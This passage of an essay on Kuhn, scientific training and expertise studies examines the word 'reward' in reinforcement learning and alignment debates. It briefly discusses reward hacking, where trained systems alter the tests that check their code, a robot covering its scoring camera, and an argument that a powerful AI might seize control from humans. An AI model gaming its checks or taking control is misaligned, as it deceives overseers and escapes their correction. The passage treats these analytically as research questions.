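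Some assumptions may also have persisted through every change in how the diagrams were used. Kaiser thinks the diagrams lasted partly because physicists taught them like older drawings of objects moving through space and time, and because they resembled photographs of particle tracks. Students at different universities learned to start a problem by drawing particles that travel, meet and separate. The physicist Philip Anderson later asked whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman". His question cannot be answered by comparing groups that all used the diagrams, because they may all have shared the habit he was worried about.

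Heinrich Hertz, who first produced radio waves, gave up his teacher's framing only in part. Buchwald (2016), in *Thomas Kuhn*, describes how Hertz learned electrodynamics in Berlin under Hermann von Helmholtz. He absorbed Helmholtz's approach so thoroughly that he solved a problem that had given Helmholtz trouble. When Hertz detected electric waves in air years later, he first took them to be the kind that Helmholtz's theory allowed. His experiments eventually convinced him that they were not, but he kept an earlier assumption about electric charge that the British followers of James Clerk Maxwell did not share.

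### What Kuhn's students learned from Kuhn

Buchwald entered Princeton in 1967, took Kuhn's course on the history of science, and became his research assistant. Kuhn assigned *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* but gave it little emphasis in class. He lectured on old scientific texts, often choosing the passage that seemed oddest or least relevant, and conveyed his view of science through examples and the way he answered questions. In a 1971 graduate seminar on thermodynamics, students had to figure out how each text worked rather than summarise it, and anyone who disagreed with Kuhn had to argue the point line by line, sometimes equation by equation.

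Buchwald says students picked up the idea of incommensurability by example, before Kuhn had explained it in any detail. He also credits the approach of his first book more to Kuhn in person than to *Structure*. He learned to look for unstated ways of working beneath what scientists said they were arguing about.

Buchwald's training under Kuhn did not commit him to Kuhn's conclusions. In *Structure*, Kuhn had written that the wave theory of light first appeared during a developing crisis in optics. Buchwald studied the episode and found no crisis at the time. He used Kuhn's way of reading to reject this example, and he was still asking the kind of question Kuhn had taught him to ask.

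This is one admiring student's recollection, and Buchwald knew Kuhn's theory of how people learn from examples, which may have influenced how he remembered his own education. Still, he later asked questions Kuhn had neglected. Kuhn cared mainly about how scientists sort things into kinds, whereas Buchwald thought that instruments often do the sorting and that a history of science had to include them. Kuhn told him he meant to think about measurement in more detail, but he never found the time.

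## Shared vocabulary and the assumptions it carries

In the 1980s Kuhn's interest in how scientists sort things into kinds became a theory about their vocabulary. He called a community's structured vocabulary its lexicon. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he argued that a word's meaning usually depends on the meanings of related words, so scientists who change how they use one term usually have to change how they use the related ones too. A student who learns such a vocabulary also learns assumptions about the world, without a teacher ever asking her to agree to them.

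### Learning force, mass and weight together

Before students can learn Newton's terms, they need words for physical objects, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe acceleration, all of which they can learn without his theory. Kuhn thought they could learn "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's senses only together with the theory.

Students learn each word much as Johnny learned "swan", from cases that a teacher shows or describes and hardly at all from definitions. For "force" these cases include a straining muscle, a stretched spring, a heavy body and some kinds of motion. Motion gives students the most trouble. Children and Aristotelians think that a thrown stone needs a force to keep it going, while a falling stone or a spinning top does not. For a Newtonian, forces act in all three cases, and only steady motion in a straight line is free of them. Nobody can show students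 a perfect example of such motion on earth, although Kuhn remembered a lecturer who tried by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Most students rely on Newton's first law, which describes the motion in words, so they learn the law and the use of "force" together.

Kuhn readily compared children with Aristotelians. In *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, Matthews (2022) quotes him as saying that the psychologist Jean Piaget's interviews with children helped teach him how to question dead scientists.

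Students then learn to measure force with a spring balance. Before Newton, people compared bodies on a pan balance, which gives the same reading on the moon as on the earth because the bodies in both pans become lighter in the same proportion. A spring balance gives a lower reading on the moon. Physicists now say that the pan balance measures mass and the spring balance measures weight.

Kuhn described two ways of learning to measure mass. In the first, which could be called the inertial route, the teacher presents Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, as a description of how bodies move, and the student uses it to measure mass. If a force of 10 newtons gives a body an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, its mass is 2 kilograms. Later she learns from observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses. On the gravitational route, the teacher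 starts with that attraction. If the earth pulls a body twice as hard as it pulls a standard kilogram in the same place, the body's mass is 2 kilograms. Later the student applies a force of 10 newtons to it, measures an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and discovers the second law.

The two students apply the words to the same things and accept the same laws, so in ordinary work nobody would notice that they learned differently. Suppose someone finds a strange lump of metal. The earth pulls it twice as hard as it pulls a standard kilogram, but a force of 10 newtons accelerates it at only 4 metres per second squared. The inertial student calculates a mass of 2.5 kilograms and concludes that gravity pulls this metal more weakly than the law of gravitation predicts. The gravitational student says the mass is 2 kilograms and the second law has failed, since 2 times 4 gives 8 newtons,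 not 10. Kuhn's example was an unexpected motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. He thought each group of scientists would be "bound by language" to keep the law it had learned as part of the vocabulary.

This result depends on Kuhn's assumption that each student learns by only one route. He said that real students usually meet a mixture of both, along with other examples, such as timing a weight as it bobs on a spring. They can then revise one law while the other examples keep the vocabulary stable, so the effect would be weaker in a real physics department. Like the two definitions of resistance, Kuhn's example illustrates the middle claim, since it concerns which repair a scientist tries first.

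Kuhn thought that if both laws failed at once, Newtonians could not describe the situation consistently in their own terms. They would have to change what "force" and "mass" meant, as physicists did when they adopted Einstein's theory. He compared them to zoologists faced with an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young. The zoologists could call it a mammal, but the word would no longer mean what it had before.

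### Local incommensurability

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend took the word "incommensurable" from mathematics, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. Both first applied it to scientific theories in print in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn recalled that he had used the term more broadly than Feyerabend but had made less sweeping claims for it.

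In Kuhn's later work, two theories are incommensurable if they cannot both be fully translated into a common language. The incommensurability is local when it affects only a cluster of connected terms and the two sides use their other words in the same way. *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) attributes incommensurability to terms for kinds of things. Kuhn thought two kinds cannot share members unless one includes the other. All dogs are animals, but no dog is a cat, and people who met a creature that was both a dog and a cat would have to redesign part of their classification.

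Kuhn's example from astronomy is the word "planet". For Ptolemy, the planets were the bodies that wander among the stars, including the sun and the moon but not the earth. For Copernicus, they included the earth but not the sun or the moon. The two groups overlap, since both contain Mars, but neither contains the other. Kuhn concluded that nobody can state "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's terms, and that Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about more than a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls this kind of mismatch taxonomic incommensurability.

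In 1750 chemists still distinguished substances mainly by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous, and being liquid was part of what made something water. According to Kuhn, they could not use this vocabulary to coherently describe a liquid that changed its state and remained the same substance. Chemists reorganised their categories in the 1780s, and the discovery that water is a compound of two gases was part of that change.

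Scholars disagree about how far Kuhn retreated from his original account of incommensurability. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) argues that his later account has little in common with the original, which also covered differences in method and observation. McDowell (2025) replies that incommensurability was always a local thesis for Kuhn and that he developed it without weakening it. Each has a point. Kuhn admitted in a footnote to *Dubbing and Redubbing* that he had overextended the idea by describing nonlinguistic forms of it. He had not realised that scientists acquire much of what seemed nonlinguistic, such as differences over instruments, while learning the language. But a difference in method can be local too, so the admission does not show that he once thought whole theories were closed to each other.

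### Translation and a second language

Kuhn borrowed an example of failed translation from a book on semantics by John Lyons. French has no general word for "mat", so a translator of "the cat sat on the mat" has to choose among *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, depending on the kind of mat. She can find a French sentence for each occasion, but no single French sentence is true on exactly the same occasions as the English one.

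Anyone who followed this example learned something about French from an explanation in English. In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson turned this kind of difficulty into a general objection. To show that other people have a different conceptual scheme, an investigator has to say how it differs from her own. She can do so only by explaining their words in her own language, which amounts to translating them. If she cannot make sense of anything they say, she has no reason to think they are speaking a language. If she can make sense of most of it, she has done so by assuming that they are right about most things, and when a sentence still sounds odd, she cannot tell whether they have a different concept or just a different opinion. Kuhn seemed an obvious target, because he explained the ideas of Aristotle and Planck in modern English.

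Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that interpreting an old theory in a later language is both possible and necessary, while translating it is neither. By translation he meant an almost mechanical process of substituting words according to a manual so that true sentences stay true. A historian instead learns the old words from examples of their use, as a child learns a first language, and then teaches them to her readers. She might explain that Aristotle's word for motion covered every change with a beginning and an end, not just changes of place. Her readers then learn a little of Aristotle's language through an explanation in English.

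Kuhn wrote that this process produces "bilinguals, not translators". A bilingual has to remember which community she is talking to. She can use "planet" in Ptolemy's sense or Copernicus's, but her listeners will misunderstand her if she mixes the two in one conversation. Kuhn therefore thought a historian could add old terms to her vocabulary only if she kept them apart from the terms she herself uses to describe the world.

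His reply works against the first part of Davidson's objection, since people do learn languages without translating them, but it is less effective against the second. Davidson could still say that Ptolemy had the same concept of a planet as Copernicus and was wrong about which bodies are planets. Much of the disagreement is about how strict a substitution has to be to count as a translation.

To make this reply, Kuhn gave up most of the strong claim. He accepted that a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another, with enough imagination and effort. He also wrote that a lexicon "supplies and bounds" the beliefs that people can conceive, but by his account a person can get past those bounds by learning a second lexicon. Something like this seems to have happened between the nineteenth-century physicists David Brewster and John Herschel. They disagreed about how matter absorbs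 light, under conditions that should have produced local incommensurability, but Brewster came to understand Herschel's position.

Vocabulary also does not explain everything that changes in a scientific revolution. Bird criticises philosophers who explain revolutions entirely by changes in concepts, and thinks habits learned from solved problems are the more promising explanation. Two researchers can use a word in the same way and still have learned to draw different inferences from it.

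### What "reward" does in the algorithm

The word "reward" in artificial intelligence shows how shared vocabulary can carry assumptions. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a program scores the results, and a training algorithm uses the scores to change the system's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. The score is called the reward.

Take a system that can press a left button or a right button and has only one parameter, θ. It presses the right button with probability

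*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

If θ is 0, it presses each button half the time. A larger θ makes it favour the right button. After each press, a simple algorithm of the type known as policy-gradient methods changes θ by

Δθ = α × *r* × *g*

Here *r* is the reward and α is a step size chosen by the programmer. The last factor, *g*, gives the direction that makes the latest action more likely. It equals 1 − *p* after a press of the right button and −*p* after a press of the left.

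Let α be 0.5, start with θ at 0, and suppose the system presses the right button:

| Reward | Change in θ | New probability of pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.44 |

The reward only multiplies the change in the parameter. This system never receives the reward as an input, because it calculates *p* from θ alone. If the programmer switched off the scoring program after training, the system would keep pressing the buttons with the same probabilities. Large systems have billions of parameters and more elaborate training algorithms, but methods of this type use the reward in the same way.

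It is still accurate to say that the algorithm tends to increase reward. If the buttons earn rewards of *r*ᵣ (right) and *r*ₗ (left), the average of *r* × *g* over many presses is

*p*(1 − *p*)*r*ᵣ − (1 − *p*)*p* *r*ₗ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*ᵣ − *r*ₗ)

The average reward is *p* *r*ᵣ + (1 − *p*)*r*ₗ, and the expression above is the rate at which it rises with θ. So on average the algorithm moves θ in the direction that increases the average reward. "Reinforcement learning maximises reward" is a fair summary of this tendency, but the equations do not imply that the system wants reward.

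Other algorithms give the second statement more support. Some train a system to predict how much reward will follow each action, then have it choose the action with the highest prediction. Such a system does compare actions by its own estimates of expected reward, so the meaning of the word depends partly on which algorithm a researcher has in mind.

### Two readings of one word

One student might first learn the word "reward" from an equation like the one for Δθ, and another from a sentence saying that an agent acts to maximise its reward. As with Kuhn's two routes to mass, the difference may not show in ordinary work, since both students can write the same program and agree about how well it runs. They are more likely to disagree about systems that nobody has built yet, because there they have to apply the word to a new case.

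A robot might learn to tidy a room by getting a higher reward when a camera counts fewer pieces of rubbish in view.

| Topic | Questions if reward is what the robot wants | Questions if reward scales changes to its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | Will the robot cover the lens? | Did it ever cover the lens in training, and what reward followed? |
| Choosing a score | Which score could a very capable robot safely maximise? | Which actions will this score strengthen, given what the robot is likely to try? |
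| After training | What will it do to keep receiving reward? | What habits has it acquired, and how will they work in another room? |

Someone who thinks of reward as a goal may never ask what the robot tried during training, while someone who thinks of it as a multiplier may dismiss the covered lens too quickly. Even if reward only scales the changes made during training, it could produce a robot that pursues reward. If the robot has done thousands of different tasks, and finding out how each was scored usually helped, training may have strengthened a general habit of looking for the scoring device. The robot could then cover a lens for the first time after training.

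The terms around "reward" are connected to it in the way Kuhn described. If reward is a goal, "agent" suggests something that has goals, and "optimal" behaviour is what the agent aims at. If reward is a multiplier, "optimal" behaviour is whatever scores highest under a rule, regardless of what the system aims at. But anyone can state both readings in ordinary English and ask which applies to a given system, so they are not incommensurable. They would support the middle claim if researchers who learned different readings went on to ask different questions, which comparing their research agendas could test.

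### Programs that "understand"

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in a memo about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL (quoted at length in Turner 2024, *Dreams of AI alignment*). He accepted naming a part of a program after its purpose when programmers already knew how to achieve that purpose, but nobody knew how to make a program understand English. A researcher who called his main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what he was supposed to show, and was likely to mislead himself more than anyone else.

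McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, and then try to convince someone that G0034 implemented part of understanding. Or the researcher could name it after what it did. If his theory was that understanding consists in finding where networks of nodes intersect, the name NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER would at least make the theory explicit. McDermott found the same fault in the programming language Conniver, which called multiple databases "contexts" and so made understanding a sentence in context sound easy. He also thought such names could backfire. People working on "mechanical translation", he joked, might have kept their government funding if they had called it word-by-word text manipulation.

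Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, applied the warning to his own field. His list of suspect terms includes "reward", "agent", "optimal", "utility", "power-seeking" and even "training". He objected to saying that AI systems "are incentivized to" do something when the speaker means the reward used in training, because this reverses cause and effect. He wrote that reward shapes the system, which "probably won't optimize the reward". "Agent" implies that a system has a will of its own, though often people use the word only because the system was trained by reinforcement learning. Fleck had noted long before that technical terms can work as slogans, but Turner was more worried about the inferences people draw from them.

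Turner said that he, too, had been misled, and in the comments he estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to these "word games". He thought new researchers were most at risk. When he mentors people, he tells them which words he finds more helpful and lets them choose. This fits the weak claim that mentors pass on vocabulary, but it is only one mentor's account of his own practice.

The original essay is personal and rather bitter. Turner said the community had failed and that he no longer trusted it. He had given up trying to communicate with most people who had belonged to it for more than about three years. He also wrote that much of the case for AI accident risk came down to "a set of subtle word games". The later version on his own site leaves all of this out and ends with an appeal to do better. It keeps most of the list and adds "hallucination" and "reasoning" models, so he softened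 his verdict on the community without withdrawing his complaint about its words. Even in 2024, he told a commenter that he had not meant the essay to prove the remark about accident risk, which was a separate belief.

### What the commenters replied

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed most directly with that remark. He agreed that many of the terms are suggestive, but said that people who have done enough technical work learn to ignore the suggestions. So even if a field uses misleading words, its conclusions may not depend on them.

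Greenblatt and Turner tested this on an argument by Ajeya Cotra. She had described an AI system that trainers reward for good performance, and argued that once it became powerful enough, seizing control from humans would maximise its reward. Turner thought the argument depended heavily on the word "reward", because without it there is less reason to single out maximising reward from all the goals the system might have learned. Greenblatt said one could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument "would stand totally fine", although he had other doubts about it.

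The substitution is a good test of whether an argument depends on a connotation. Many things coincide with reinforcement during training, including finished tasks, pleased supervisors and high numbers in a computer. The reworded argument still lacks a reason to expect the system to pursue one of these rather than another, and the danger depends partly on which one it pursues. Greenblatt himself thought it very unlikely that a system would care about the number in the computer.

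Another commenter wanted people to criticise arguments rather than words. They used "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, without implying an inner consciousness that anticipates things, and did not want to prove this every time they spoke. They argued that if a speaker draws a bad conclusion from a loose term, a critic can unpack the term and show the mistake. Turner answered that he usually does wait for a mistake. He had concluded that people were confused only after talking to them and finding errors that matched the connotations of their words.

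Some commenters defended loose terms. One argued that nobody yet understands agency well enough to define it, and that replacing the word with "trained by reinforcement learning" would give researchers a false sense that they did. The vague word at least reminds them that something is missing. McDermott's rule works well for code because a programmer can read what the code does, but there may be no G0034 to point to when the subject is agency in general. By contrast, a commenter with the username "mesaoptimizer" said they no longer endorsed the concept they had named themselves after. In alignment, the term means a trained system that itself searches for ways to meet a goal.

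The most practical suggestion was to ask for a typical example. This commenter said that people who try to define "optimization pressure" usually get it wrong, even when they use the term sensibly. If somebody claims that an unbounded optimiser would want to take over the world, a listener can ask for an example of such an optimiser. The speaker might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and keeps finding more material to turn into shoes. The listener can then ask whether any AI that anyone knows how to build would "want" shoes in that way. If Kuhn was right that people learn terms from examples, this question addresses the source of the assumption.

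It does not always work. Another commenter found that general advice to think of concrete examples achieves little, because the examples people offer often contain more suggestive terms. The left-shoe AI example, for instance, already includes the word "want". The commenter also saw these confusions mostly in junior people and suspected that the way the field recruits was partly to blame. Very junior members introduce even newer people to the field, often in conversations that are long enough for an analogy but too short to explain an algorithm.

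Keeping two meanings in mind is also tiring. One participant described tracking both what a speaker probably means by a term and what the participant would mean by it, and being unable to do this when tired. Kuhn's bilingual historian has to make the same effort, but she has the advantage of usually knowing which language she is reading.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Turner's prediction that systems probably won't optimise reward is a claim about what training produces, so choice of words can't settle it. Systems trained by reinforcement learning sometimes earn high scores without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests meant to check their code. Researchers call this reward hacking. It may reflect a desire for reward, but it would also happen if altering tests had earned high scores during training and so become more likely.

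An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing what determines the score. Suppose a system has learned to alter tests. In a new task, she lets it discover that the score depends only on something it has never had reason to produce, such as the number of comments in the code. If the system has only a habit, it should keep altering tests, but if it pursues the score, it should start adding comments. She would have to make sure the system didn't treat the information about scoring as an instruction, perhaps by having the user ask for code without comments. The results might vary between systems, and might change as a system's training continued.

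## Whether training changes what people see or selects those who already saw it

Researchers choose their supervisors and are chosen by them, so the members of a group may have thought alike before they joined it. People who study human training can't rule this out by training the same physicist twice and changing one condition, as an experimenter can with an AI system.

Suppose a hundred students want to work on animal behaviour. Half are most curious about how animals learn, and half about how behaviour evolves. A supervisor who studies learning takes ten of them, eight of whom share her interest. Two years later, the other two have moved to a different laboratory. A visitor who sees that the remaining eight all care most about learning might think the supervisor had taught them to, but none of the ten students changed their mind.

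An investigator could question students when they arrive and again later, but people also change as they get older and as their field moves on. She therefore needs a comparison group that did not get the training, or got it later, and some assurance that the students' own interests did not decide which group they joined. Few studies of experts meet these conditions.

### Sorting physics problems

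Bird supported his account of learning from solved problems with an experiment on how people group physics exercises. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems in mechanics to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of the subject. They asked each person to sort the problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

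Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates mostly sorted the problems by the objects in them, putting a merry-go-round with a rotating disk, for example, and one block on a slope with another. The doctoral students sorted by the physical law they would use, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. Their piles were more useful, since problems that depend on the same law have similar solutions. But the doctoral students were slower, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

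The researchers then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared with different laws. Two of them differed only in the question at the end. Chi and colleagues describe how one person at each of four levels sorted the problems. A novice sorted by objects, and put two problems under "energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by laws but still made separate piles for different objects. A graduate student sorted by laws with a few mistakes, and a professor's piles matched the researchers' analysis for all but one problem. The professor had an advantage because he had already thought about how to solve these problems for another task.

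In a further test, eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had also circled, so they had apparently not found clues that the novices overlooked. The two groups differed in what they inferred from the words. Two physicists who explained their reasoning aloud mentioned features that no problem stated, such as a "before and after situation", which suggested to them that some quantity stayed the same.

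Nobody had tested the doctoral students in the 1981 study when they were beginners. Perhaps people who look for laws are more likely to enjoy physics and stay in it. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, each of more than a hundred students, and got results that contrast with those from 1981. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they compared these classes with graduate students and found considerable overlap between the two groups. If it is mainly the beginners who already sort by laws who go on to a doctorate, selection explains part of the original difference. It can hardly explain all of it, because nobody can sort problems by the conservation of momentum before learning what it is.

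The experiment also provides little evidence about what physicists are unable to see. Chi and colleagues asked participants to group problems by solution, and a doctoral student could presumably have put all the spring problems together if asked. Every participant also received problems that someone else had written.

### Missing what is in plain view

Other experimenters have looked for cases in which expertise gets in the way. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One used a pattern that experienced players know well, and the other was less familiar but took fewer moves. Asked to find the shortest win, the players tended to find the familiar one and miss the other. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, players of similar strength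 found the shorter win.

The players who had seen the familiar win said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they looked mostly at the squares that mattered to the win they already had. This resembles what Fleck and Kuhn described, since a solution learned through long practice kept people from noticing another without their realizing it. Selection is also less of a worry here than in the physics experiment, because the researchers changed the position and compared similar players. But the players had not lost the ability to see the shorter win, since they could find it once the familiar one was gone. A beginner would not have done better either. In related work, the same researchers found that the strongest players were the least likely to miss the shorter win.

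Similarly, a radiologist who has found one abnormality in an image may be less likely to notice others, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something visible because one's attention is on something else. In the best-known study of this in radiology, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists and untrained people to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had added a picture of a gorilla to several of the images.

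In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) adapted the idea for fingerprints. They recruited 40 Australian fingerprint analysts, all with at least a year of training, and 40 people with none. Each participant compared six pairs of prints and decided whether both came from the same finger. In the last pair, one print contained a gorilla, which was a centimetre high and near the edge for half the participants. For the rest, it was made of thickened ridges and covered nearly the whole print.

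| Hidden picture | Experts who noticed it | Novices who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 4 of 24 | None |
| Small gorilla at the edge of a fingerprint | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large gorilla across a fingerprint | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

In the radiology study, 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, but the untrained searchers did worse. Writers who use the study to show that training blinds people usually leave out the second result. For the small gorilla in the fingerprint, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

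The large gorilla is the exception, and it fits Fleck's theory. Ridges look thicker when a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to disregard thickness when they compare prints. Robson and Tangen suggest that the analysts disregarded the gorilla for the same reason, so missing it may have been part of their skill. The analysts were also much better at the actual task. They made the correct decision 93 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the novices, and spent about twice as long on the final pair.

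The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It rests on 40 people, and the difference is no longer significant if one counts only those who mentioned the gorilla unprompted. The analysts were about 43 years old on average and the novices about 22, and older people may be more likely to miss unexpected objects. Robson and Tangen reply that age should then also have made the analysts worse at noticing the small gorilla, but they were not worse. Nobody tested the analysts before their training, so the experiment does not quite show that they lost an ability they once had.

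Even a confirmed result would not establish the strong claim, because someone who overlooks a gorilla while comparing fingerprints may still be able to see it when someone points to it. The finding is relevant to research because scientists sometimes get a new question from something odd in their data, as Röntgen did from a glowing screen. Training that teaches them to disregard such things could make them miss the question without making it any harder to understand.

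### Economics students and their courses

Economics is a convenient subject for studying selection because many people suspect that its students either learn to be selfish or were selfish already. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) lists several comparisons between economics students and others. For instance, economics students share less of their possible lottery winnings and are more inclined to maximise profit in imaginary business decisions. Either training or selection could explain these differences.

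Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, used records from the University of Zurich, where students could give money to two social funds, to test whether studying economics makes students less generous or whether less generous students choose it. They concluded that the differences in giving came from who chose the subject and that studying it did not make students less generous.

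Other courses do seem to have changed people. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Cantoni and others of a new school curriculum that the Chinese government introduced in stages. Students did not choose the curriculum, and it made them more sceptical of free markets, as the government intended. Ash and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ifcher and Zarghamee in which a brief economics lesson changed how people behaved in games about sharing and cooperation. So whether training changes people depends on the course and on what the investigators measure. Opinions about markets may be easier to change than giving a few francs to a fund, which may be a settled habit. None of these studies examined what students wanted to investigate.

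### Federal judges at a beach hotel

Ash and colleagues have the best evidence that teaching can change how trained professionals think. From 1976 to 1998, a law and economics centre ran a two-week economics course for American federal judges. The course taught them to consider what a legal rule costs, whom it deters and how people will respond to it. The teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the centre paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

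Ash and colleagues compared judges who attended the course in different years. Comparing attendees with judges who never went would have been misleading, because judges chose whether to apply. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take. The organisers accepted them in order of application and moved the rest to later sessions, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue.

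Suppose Judge A attends in 1980, while Judge B, on the same court, has to wait until 1984. Between 1979 and 1982, A's votes against government agencies rise from 40 to 60 percent of such cases, and B's rise from 40 to 45 percent. If A would otherwise have changed as B did, the course accounts for the remaining 15 percentage points. Ash and colleagues did this for all the judges at once with an equation that, in simplified form, is

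*Y* = *J* + *C* + γ*Z* + error

*Y* is the outcome in one case, such as a vote against an agency. *J* is a fixed number for each judge that accounts for lasting differences between judges, and *C* is a fixed number for each court in each year that accounts for changes affecting everyone on that court. *Z* is 0 before the judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, so γ measures the change that followed it. The courts largely assign cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year receive similar cases.

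| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | About 0.3 standard deviations, and about 0.5 before 1987 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up about 6 percentage points |
| The same, excluding drug crimes | Up about 8 percentage points |

The researchers measured economic language with a program that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They then calculated how close each opinion came to words such as "externality" and "deterrence". The judges did not adopt academic language in general, and their use of statistical terms did not increase. They seem to have taken up the concepts of economics without its quantitative methods.

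The figures for drug crimes suggest the judges learned something specific. Friedman, who lectured on the course, wanted to legalise recreational drugs. After the course, the share of drug offenders sent to prison rose by only about 4 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Ash and colleagues discuss weaknesses in these results. In some versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to vote more often against agencies in the three years before they attended. The trend disappears in other versions, but the researchers cannot rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing. The effect on language fades in the long run. The result for agencies also depends on weighting each judge equally in each year, and does not hold when busier courts count for more.

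After the lectures, the centre sent the judges reading material and invited them to further events. Those appointed by Republican presidents also became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Some of the effect could have come from the people the judges now associated with, which would fit Fleck's view that people acquire a thought style by joining those who hold it. This possibility makes it harder to isolate the effect of the lectures.

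Ash and colleagues' lowest estimate is that the course raised the share of conservative votes on economic cases by 5 percentage points. It comes from a smaller sample of cases that other researchers had classified by hand. Before the course, 46 percent of these votes were conservative, which left 54 percent that the course could have changed. It changed roughly 9 percent of those (5 divided by 54). An effect of this size looks like persuasion rather than the compulsion that Fleck described.

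Federal judges do not choose their cases, and Ash and colleagues could measure the effect of the course only because the courts assigned cases at random. Their main results therefore show that training changed how judges answered questions they were given. The results on language go slightly further, since a judge who starts asking what a rule will deter may be raising a question that the lawyers did not. But she raises it to decide a dispute that someone else brought to court, whereas a researcher has to choose which problem to work on for the next three years.

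### Do students stay with their advisers' questions?

Several large studies compare researchers with their doctoral advisers. One, *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026), uses language models to measure how similar two authors' writing styles are. Students were about 43 percent closer to their advisers than to random authors in the same field. Shared topics cannot fully explain this, because students who later wrote in a different field from their adviser's were still about 27 percent closer than chance. Having a doctorate from the same university made almost no difference.

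The study also illustrates selection. Pairs of unrelated authors who shared a surname were about 18 percent closer in writing style than random pairs, probably because they often shared a language background. An adviser and a student who grew up speaking the same language would therefore write somewhat alike even if they had never met. The likeness between advisers and students is much larger, and the study rejects the idea that students simply choose advisers who already write as they do. Advisers may pass on their style partly by correcting drafts.

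A researcher's range of topics is closely related to their choice of questions. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) measures how widely scientists explore different fields during their careers and finds that they tend to resemble their main adviser in this respect. The resemblance is weaker for an adviser's later students and when the adviser is much further along in their career than the student. The study concludes that scientists learn how widely to explore from their advisers.

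Selection could produce the same resemblance if curious students look for advisers who work on many things. The period in which people trained may also matter, since the same study found that the share of wide-ranging scientists fell during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines it examined. An adviser and a student close in age started out when similar habits were common, which could make them more alike than a pair thirty years apart. Two scientists can also range equally widely without working on any of the same questions.

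*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) measures how far a former student's topics are from their mentor's, using co-citation, which links two papers when later papers cite both. Former students tended to get the most citations if they worked on topics moderately distant from their mentor's. Many surpassed their mentors in these topics, and they also took up new ones.

A student may stay near her mentor's questions for the sake of her career, even if she has noticed other questions that interest her. In citation records, she may look the same as a student to whom those other questions never occurred. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask both students which projects they had considered and rejected.

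### How the three claims fare

The evidence supports the weak claim. Judges began to write more like economists after taking the economics course, compared with similar judges who were still waiting for a place. Shared background is also unlikely to explain how closely doctoral students' writing resembles their advisers'.

The middle claim, that training changes which questions people ask, is plausible, but nobody has measured this effect directly. The studies that deal best with selection, those of the judges and the Chinese students, measured decisions and opinions. So did the experiments with physicists, chess players and fingerprint analysts, who worked on tasks the experimenters had set. The studies that follow scientists' own choices of topic cannot separate what advisers taught from whom they attracted. The claim is therefore an inference from neighbouring evidence. It would be odd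 if training changed how people answer questions but not which ones they ask, and the judges' language is slight evidence that it affects the questions too.

None of this supports the strong claim. The fingerprint analysts overlooked something that novices saw, and the chess players missed a shorter win while a familiar one was available. Neither experiment involved a question that participants still could not understand after someone explained it. The chess players easily found the shorter win in the altered position, which suggests that expertise directs attention without removing the ability to look elsewhere.

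A research school could easily gather the missing evidence for the middle claim. Some doctoral programmes have new students spend a few months in several laboratories before they choose one. The programme could assign the first placement at random. Before and after it, each student would read the same set of puzzling results, write down the questions they would most like to pursue, and rate a list of questions written by others. If students' preferences moved closer to those of their assigned supervisor, selection could not explain the change. The ratings would also show whether students had stopped thinking of the other questions or had only come to value them less.

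## Small alignment communities as thought collectives

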